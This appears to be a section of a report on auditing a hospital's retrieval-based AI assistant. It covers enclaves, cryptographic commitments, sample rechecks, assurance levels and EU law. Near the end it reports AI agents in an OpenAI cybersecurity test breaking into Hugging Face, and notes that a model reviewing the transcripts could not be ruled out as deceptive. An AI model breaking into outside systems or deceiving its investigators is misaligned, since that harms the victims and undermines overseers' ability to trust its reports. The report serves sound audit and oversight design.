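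| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary machine, 4 cores | Ordinary machine, 8 cores | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give a ratio of 21.7 in their introduction, but that figure compares the ordinary four-core machine with the GPU. Encryption explains little of the difference, since the enclave was only 10% slower than an ordinary machine with the same number of cores. The enclave required a larger machine at twice the hourly price, and most of the remaining difference came from running the model without a GPU.

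For the hospital, speed would be a bigger problem than price. With five 512-token passages per question, the generator would have to process about 1.3 million tokens for 500 questions. At 1.84 tokens per second, that would take eight days and cost about $74, not including the judge's checks of the claims. It might take less time, because models usually process input faster than they generate output.

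The GPU was more accurate partly because it ran the uncompressed model, though it also had a longer context. If the hospital tested a compressed generator but nurses used the full one, the signed score would be for a different system from the one in use.

GPUs with their own enclave mode avoid most of this overhead. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured a 4% to 8% slowdown on NVIDIA's H100. They also ran three retrieval methods and a document database inside an Intel enclave, and this took 6% to 7% longer than running them without protection. Intel supported the study and provided hardware, but the measurements suggest that the slowdown from running retrieval in an enclave is acceptable.

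The H100 protects data less thoroughly than a processor enclave does because it doesn't encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs. A generator too large for one GPU could run across several protected machines, but data would move between them at 3 gigabytes per second instead of 40. NVIDIA's newer B100 encrypts both its memory and its links.

### The double-blind pilot

Trask and colleagues used an H100 enclave to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on private prompts from MLCommons's AILuminate safety benchmark. No model had processed these prompts before. Google wanted to keep the model's parameters secret, and the evaluators wanted to keep the prompts out of Google's training data. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, took part as an evaluator, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts.

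*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the work in August. A 2024 trial used the same basic design, but only with the old GPT-2 model and five rows of public test data.

In this design, either party can start the enclave, and the party that does can also switch it off but has no other privilege. The parties may exchange mock versions of the model and the benchmark so that each can write code that works with the other's. They then upload the real versions and review each other's code, which runs only after both have approved it.

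Reviewing the code could reveal trade secrets, so a party may hide parts of it. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. These functions, such as adding two tables of numbers, can't send data out of the enclave.

The pilot fell short of this design in two ways. First, Google's engineers judged that replacing all the proprietary code that runs Gemini would be too much work, so some of that code was not on the approved list and AVERI could not inspect it. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it. Second, outsiders can't recompile the enclave's operating system and get identical hashes, and Google's own services sign and verify the attestation report.

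The second problem matters more because Google also owned the model and the cloud. An enclave protects its users on the assumption that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer won't work together against them, but AVERI needed protection from Google itself. A hospital and its auditor could avoid this conflict by renting an enclave from a company with no interest in the assistant's score. Google Cloud acknowledges that customers in regulated fields such as healthcare may require third-party attestation.

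Trask and colleagues put the computing slowdown at under 5%, but they cite a 2023 NVIDIA article and report no measurement of their own. They found that legal agreements and code review delayed the work more than computing did. A hospital should expect at least as much delay, since its lawyers would also have to consider patient data.

No scores from the pilot were published, so it is evidence that organisations can agree to such a test, but it doesn't show how safely Gemini behaves. AVERI's staff decrypted the model's outputs and scored them outside the enclave. The hospital couldn't allow this, because its assistant's outputs contain text from its documents.

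### Putting a corpus in the enclave

MedPerf is now closer to the hospital's situation. Mitchell reports that it now also runs in enclaves on H100 machines in Google's cloud, where neither Google nor the other participants can see the patient data or the model code. The enclave receives patient data only after attestation. But the hospital's corpus changes daily and parts of it appear in the assistant's answers, while a collection of brain scans can stay fixed for a whole study.

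The enclave has to hold the whole index, because testing on a sample would make retrieval too easy. Palanisamy and colleagues warn that enclaves have limited memory, but the hospital's index would fit in a current one. With 1,024 four-byte numbers per vector, 2.2 million vectors take up 9 gigabytes, and the text brings the total to about 13.5. The confidential H100 machine that Chrapek and colleagues rented had 320 gigabytes of main memory. An archive a hundred times larger than the hospital's would need about 1,350 gigabytes and would have to be split.

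The embedding model, the generator, the filters and the judge also have to run inside the enclave. If the hospital uses a hosted generator, each call from the assistant sends the question and passages out of the enclave. The provider could then read the auditor's questions, and the hospital might see them in its account logs. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, accept such outside calls in their system. Their public enclave code lists the services it contacts, and each user decides whether to trust them.

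The auditor's scoring program poses a different risk. It reads the passages and has to produce an output, so a dishonest program could hide text in the scores. With 500 separate pass or fail verdicts, it can encode 500 bits, or 62 characters at eight bits each, which is enough for a name and a diagnosis. Even one percentage stored as an ordinary 64-bit number can hold eight characters, enough for many surnames. A whole number from 0 to 500 carries just under nine bits, because it has only 501 possible values.

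The hospital should therefore allow only a few whole numbers as output and limit how often the auditor can run the test. Ten runs that each return one number could together still leak eleven characters of text. An approved list of functions wouldn't prevent this, because a program can turn text into numbers with ordinary arithmetic. The hospital has to read all of the scoring code, so the auditor can keep only the questions and planted documents secret.

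Jin and colleagues point out that attestation covers the program measured at the start, but not what someone loads into it later. If a later file can run commands, it can bypass the program's safeguards. The enclave should therefore treat the auditor's secret files as text and never execute them.

Since the hospital can't read the questions beforehand, the program has to enforce the limit on questions about the same document. It can withhold the score if too many questions retrieve the same document. The hospital could also read the questions after the test, but the auditor would then need new ones for the next round.

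Error messages need similar care because they could quote the passage that caused a fault. MedPerf's early users complained that it logged too little about errors, which made faults hard to find. An enclave that holds documents should reveal even less, so the auditor should first run its package on a stand-in corpus, where both sides can read every message.

Nobody can read the failures during the enclave test, so nobody can see the judge's mistakes either. The enclave could finalize and sign the raw score, then release a random sample of answers and passages to cleared hospital staff, whose labels would be used to correct for the judge's bias. Releasing the sample would again reveal some of the questions, and the auditor would have to trust the hospital's labels or send a cleared person to check them.

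### What the signed result covers

Attestation identifies the program that ran, but doesn't show that the program works well. Jin and colleagues used it to prove that an AI agent's answers had passed through a particular safety filter. In simulated attacks, their checks detected every change to the filter, the report or the answer, but the filter caught only 54% of unsafe content in their test. Similarly, a judge with too generous a cut-off would give the hospital an authentic but inflated support rate.

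Someone also has to decide which hashes count as approved. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) designed an attested system for scoring research proposals. He argues that an agency has a conflict of interest if it maintains the list of approved versions for its own system, and prefers that an independent body maintain it. For the hospital, that body could be the regulator.

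Bicakci's system records a hash of each original proposal and another of the cleaned text the model receives, so an auditor can detect whether the agency removed anything in between. The hospital would likewise need to hash both its original documents and the index. If it hashed only the index, an auditor couldn't tell if the indexing software had dropped a scanned letter.

Even complete hashes don't show that the corpus in the enclave is the one nurses search. The hospital could load a copy without the withdrawn protocols, and the enclave would sign an accurate score for that copy. Even a complete copy goes out of date when the next email arrives. The auditor therefore needs separate evidence to connect the test to the live system.

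### Cryptographic proofs

Some cryptographic methods would remove the need to trust a chip. With a zero-knowledge proof, the hospital could show, without revealing the inputs, that a particular program had produced its score. Bicakci wrote in April 2026 that generating such proofs still took too much computation to be practical for language models with tens of billions of parameters.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Chrapek and colleagues say it can make operations up to 10,000 times slower. At that rate, an answer that normally takes two seconds would take more than five hours, and 500 answers would take almost four months. The method also doesn't prove that the computer ran the right program.

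Retrieval adds further difficulties. Palanisamy and colleagues describe search over encrypted vectors as requiring heavy computation and being less flexible than ordinary vector search. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* lists two goals for future research: practical proofs that a system returned the correct top passages, and practical proofs that an answer came from an untampered collection. For now, an enclave is the only practical way to hide both the hospital's corpus from the auditor and the auditor's questions from the hospital.

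## How far outsiders can trust results they did not produce

A regulator reads that the hospital's assistant passed 450 of 500 questions on a test the hospital wrote, ran and scored itself. The regulator can accept the figure or ask an outsider to check it, though there are good arguments for leaving most of the testing to the hospital.

### Testing by the operator and testing by an outsider

The main argument for in-perimeter testing is access. The hospital's testers search the real documents with a nurse's permissions, and they can read every failed answer next to the passages behind it. Without such access, Munin's developers could not have found the gap in their search log. The hospital can also repeat the whole test the night after an update, while an auditor who visits once a year can't tell whether a change made between visits broke the retriever. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal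 for auditing the leading AI developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

One reason for an external audit is that the hospital wants a good result and controls everything the result depends on. An audit helps even if the hospital is honest. The people who built the assistant tend to test it against attacks they have already thought of, while an outside team that has attacked thirty other assistants knows techniques the builders have never seen. An outside team can also run the same test at many hospitals, and it is hard to judge whether 90% is a good score without that comparison.

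An outside auditor may not be independent, though. If the hospital chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor may expect future work to depend on a favorable report, even if the current fee doesn't. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the industry to move towards payment that doesn't come directly from the audited company.

The hospital is better placed than an outsider to find faults, but an outsider's report of them is more credible. The outsider can therefore often help most by making the hospital's own tests hard to skew in its favor, and then checking a sample of the results.

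### How to flatter a result without forging it

An operator can make a weak assistant look good while reporting every number truthfully, most simply by choosing easy questions. Suppose the assistant answers 95% of easy questions correctly and 70% of difficult ones. It would score 82.5% on a test with equal numbers of each, and 92.5% on a test with nine easy questions for every difficult one.

The operator can also raise the score by cleaning only the test copy of the index. In the earlier example, 9 of the hospital's 50 failures came from withdrawn documents. If staff delete those documents from the test copy but not from the live system, and the assistant then answers all nine questions correctly, the score rises from 90% to 91.8% with no improvement for the nurses.

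Injection tests invite tuning to a known attack set, which can bring the measured success rate close to zero without stopping reworded attacks.

Finally, the operator can run the test several times and report the best run. If the assistant obeys 1% of planted instructions, a run of 100 independent attempts has a 37% chance of having no successful attempts. With five such runs, each using new documents, there is a 90% chance that at least one has no successful attempts. The hospital could then truthfully report that the assistant had resisted all 100 attempts.

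None of this has to be deliberate. Someone who notices a bad scan while preparing the test may fix it, and someone who gets a poor result may blame the network and start again.

| Practice | Remedy | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy questions | Both sides fix a pool of questions in advance, and the auditor's random seed selects from it | The whole pool may be easy |
| Cleaning the test index | The hospital publishes a hash of the corpus snapshot before the run | Staff may have cleaned the corpus before the snapshot |
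| Tuning to known attacks | The auditor writes new attacks and publishes only their hash before the run | The hospital may know the auditor's usual methods |
| Reporting the best run | Both sides fix the number of runs in advance, and the auditor rechecks records on the premises | The hospital may have practised on another machine |

A seed is a number that a program uses to generate a series of apparently random choices. Anyone with the seed can reproduce the choices, so the hospital can confirm that the auditor didn't pick the questions by hand.

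### Commitments before the run

Publishing a file's hash commits a party to the file without disclosing it. A Merkle tree lets the hospital prove that one document was in its corpus without showing the auditor all the others, as it would have to if it hashed the whole corpus as one file. Software hashes each document, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. For 200,000 documents this takes 18 rounds. To prove later that a protocol was in the snapshot, the hospital gives the auditor the protocol and 18 other hashes, from which the auditor recalculates the root.

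*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies the same idea to training data. Its developers publish the dataset's root, a sampling seed, and scripts that check individual entries against the root.

The hospital should add a secret random string to each document before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who already has a copy of an incident report could hash it, compare the result with the hashes in a proof, and perhaps learn that the report is in the corpus. The auditor needs the same protection for short test questions, which the hospital might guess.

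The order of events matters as much as the hashes:

1. The auditor names a time at short notice. The hospital takes a snapshot of the live corpus and publishes the root, the number of documents, and a hash of the assistant's software and settings.
2. The auditor publishes a hash of the question pool, the planted documents and the scoring rules, and both sides agree on the number of runs.
3. The auditor announces a seed, which selects the questions from the pool.
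4. The hospital runs the test and publishes a hash of all the records, including failures and interrupted runs.
5. The auditor announces a second seed, which selects the records to recheck.

If the hospital knew the second seed before step 4, it could make sure that the records it selects were sound. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) likewise requires that a model's owner not learn the auditor's later challenges before sending the messages those challenges test. The hospital may also suspect the auditor of trying many seeds until one selects an embarrassing sample. *SciCheck* (2026), a method for verifying that someone carried out a training run, uses a value that doesn't exist until after the commitment to choose its samples, such as the next block hash on a digital ledger.

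Software can enforce part of this procedure. *FLMNet* (2026), a study of models that predict clicks on advertisements, describes a tool that opens the test data only for models on a list fixed beforehand. The tool writes a receipt for each model before calculating its score, and won't run again after an interruption. But it can't detect a run in a different output folder. *MemStrata* (2026), which tests a memory system for language models, lists similar limits for hashes and signatures, which don't stop a dishonest reporter from inventing a run, using known answers or selecting favourable outcomes elsewhere.

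A hash also can't show that the snapshot was complete. To test this, the auditor can pick random entries from lists kept outside the corpus and ask the hospital to show that each document is in the snapshot. These lists could include the pharmacy's register of numbered notices, the mail server's delivery log and the list of withdrawn protocols. Some documents may be missing for innocent reasons, such as an email retention limit. But if nearly all the missing documents are withdrawn protocols that nurses can still retrieve, someone has deliberately left them out.

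### Rechecking a sample on the premises

The auditor can recheck a random sample instead of all 500 records. If a share f of the records is false and the auditor checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With 5% false records and a sample of 60, this is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

| Share of false records | Chance that 60 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
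|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 2% | 70% | 149 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |

The formula treats the supply of records as unlimited. With exactly 25 false records among 500, the chance is slightly higher, at 96%. The auditor can raise it a little further by sampling only from the 450 passes, since the hospital has no reason to report a pass as a failure.

Each record contains a question, the retrieved passages, the answer and the judge's verdict. To check a record, a cleared auditor on the premises first reruns the question on the committed snapshot and compares the new passages, answer and verdict with those in the record. The auditor then reads the passages and decides whether the verdict was right.

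These stages need separate counts because the judge makes mistakes even when the hospital is honest. In the earlier example, the judge disagreed with staff on 7% of claims. If 7% of the records had a wrong verdict for this reason, a sample of 60 would contain at least one 99% of the time, so finding one would not be evidence that the hospital cheated. A record that the auditor can't reproduce is more suspicious, but small numerical differences between runs can change an answer, and a generator that chooses words at random may answer differently each time. The hospital should therefore fix the generator's random seed for the test, or the auditor should run a disputed question several times.

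Even if all 60 sampled records are sound, the auditor can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 5% of all records are false. If 5% were false, a true pass rate of 85% could be reported as 90%, so a regulator whose minimum is 88% would need a larger sample.

The recheck discloses little compared with a full audit. The auditor reads at most 300 passages on site, five for each of 60 records. At 15 minutes per record, the work takes 15 hours.

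### More questions or more access

An auditor who can't get all the access, data and compute they want has to choose which to ask for. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far one of these resources can replace another. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied each probe's size, its number of queries, and how much of the audited model it had access to.

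In one experiment, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The audited models were 1,650 small classifiers with five inputs each. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the model's internal layers reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. The fairness gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough outputs to average and a probe large enough to learn from them.

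Another experiment, with 1,500 similar classifiers, tested whether a probe could detect manipulated responses. A dishonest developer received one input but returned the model's response to a different one, chosen to look plausible. A probe given only the final yes-or-no prediction did no better than guessing (an AUROC of about 0.50), regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, and full access to the internal layers added about another 0.11, bringing the average to only about 0.69.

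Goyal and colleagues also tried to detect lies in four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. On average, a probe without access to any internal layer scored 0.90 after training on 3,000 transcripts, while a probe with access to one internal layer scored 0.92 after only 100, so more data did not make up for the missing access. The probes did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. Even with the most data and full access, they averaged 0.67 on these, compared with 0.99 on the kind used in training.

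The exact exchange rates don't transfer to the hospital, because a classifier with five inputs has no documents, retriever or citations. An assistant's answer also carries far more information than a yes or no, so an auditor with query access can detect more than the probe that saw only predictions. For example, the auditor could email a notice to the live system and ask about it an hour later. If the hospital were answering from a cleaned copy, the notice would probably be missing.

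The reasoning behind the results applies here better than the numbers do. Asking more test questions helps an auditor estimate how often the assistant is right, but it won't expose a substituted system whose answers were chosen to look normal. An auditor who suspects the hospital of such a substitution should ask for the retrieval logs and a hash of the software. However, retrieval logs differ from a model's internal layers, and Goyal and colleagues did not test them.

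### An outside investigation with a narrow scope

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Goyal and colleagues cite the outside investigation of this break-in as an example of investigators having limited authority. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

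METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators' own report, confirms each of these limits but makes some look less severe. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had planned only two days on site, but OpenAI invited the team back twice, and METR says the extra data greatly strengthened the report. OpenAI said the main model was also closed to its own researchers. METR could describe the general terms of the work without OpenAI's approval, and it says OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

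One less obvious restriction was that the investigators could not search OpenAI's systems and had to request data. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader one, which brought the total to about 1,300. The team then looked for the transcripts behind 100 randomly chosen agent messages and concluded that the agents in their set had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. Many transcripts had gaps, however, so the set captured only slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on their message board. The hospital's auditor could use the same sampling method to check whether a corpus snapshot is complete.

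The team also had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, because there was so much text. METR acknowledges that it could not rule out deception by this model, and that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected its judgement during drafting. It stands by its conclusions.

The agreed scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, whether its planned repairs would work and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The six days of work produced a detailed account of what the agents did, but readers can't treat it as an assessment of OpenAI's security.

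The hospital could restrict an audit just as effectively by allowing questions about treatment protocols but not about the shared mailboxes, where injected instructions are most likely to arrive. The contract should let the auditor publish the scope, every refused request and the number of redactions, even if the details stay confidential.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers of an audit know what kinds of error it could have missed:

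| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, some internal documents | Obvious failures, large gaps between policy and documentation | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs, interviews with staff | Careless practice, selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
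| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and records, continuous monitoring | Most concealment | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including hidden systems | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

These rough estimates are for companies that develop the most advanced models, and an audit of one hospital assistant should cost far less. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for such companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. As of January 2026, they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

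Query access to the hospital's assistant would correspond roughly to AAL-1, where the auditor trusts most of what the operator says. At AAL-2, the auditor can detect selective reporting by reproducing a sample of the operator's own tests. Advance commitments and an on-site recheck would bring the hospital close to AAL-2 for detecting selective reporting, without years of monitoring.

Two other recommendations suit a hospital. If an operator refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion instead of leaving a gap in the report. An audit result should also lapse when its assumptions no longer hold, so the hospital's certificate could name the generator, the retriever settings and the snapshot date. A new generator would invalidate the certificate immediately, while ordinary additions to the corpus would trigger a small monthly retest.

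### What EU law gives assessors

So far, the auditor's access has depended on the hospital's consent. The European Union's AI Act gives some assessors a legal right to confidential data. Under its Annex VII, the provider of a high-risk AI system must give the notified body examining it full access to the training, validation and testing data, where appropriate through a remote connection and with security safeguards. A notified body is an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it carries out its own. It can also get access to the model and its parameters, but only if it makes a reasoned request and other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

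Article 78 protects the provider in return by requiring authorities and notified bodies to keep trade secrets and other confidential information to themselves. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it.

These provisions may not help the hospital's auditor much. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider assesses its own system, and the full Annex VII procedure mainly concerns biometrics. An assistant that only finds and quotes internal documents may not be high-risk, although one that recommends treatment could count as a medical device. Annex VII refers to data for training, validation and testing, but not to documents that a system searches in daily use. A snapshot used for a test might count as testing data, but the wording is unclear.

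Article 78 has applied since August 2025, but the duties for high-risk systems have not begun. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, an amending law moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, and probably afterwards for many retrieval systems, an auditor's access will depend on a contract.

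### Comparing the arrangements

An operator of the hospital's size usually does best to start with its own testing, with advance commitments and an outside recheck. An enclave is worth the extra cost if the auditor needs to reuse secret tests, and a cleared visitor is better if the auditor needs to understand why answers fail. The ratings below are based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Arrangement | Realism | Independence | Disclosure risk | Cost | Repeatability |
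|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's own tests | High | Low | Low | Low once set up | After every change |
| Operator's tests with commitments and an outside recheck | High | Medium | Low: a cleared auditor reads a few hundred passages | Medium | Tests after every change, rechecks once or twice a year |
| Outsider's tests on a stand-in corpus | Low | High | Very low | Low | At any time |
| Query access | Medium: real answers but no passages | Medium: the hospital could substitute another system | High: every answer leaves the perimeter | Low | Until the auditor reaches the question limit |
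| Cleared auditor on site | High | High, unless the hospital chooses and pays the auditor | Medium: visitors remember what they read | High | Once or twice a year |
| Auditor's code run by the hospital | High | Low to medium: the hospital can practise | Low | Medium | Often, but with new questions each time |
| Enclave | High if the snapshot is complete | High | Low if the output is a few whole numbers | High at first | Often, within a limit on total output |
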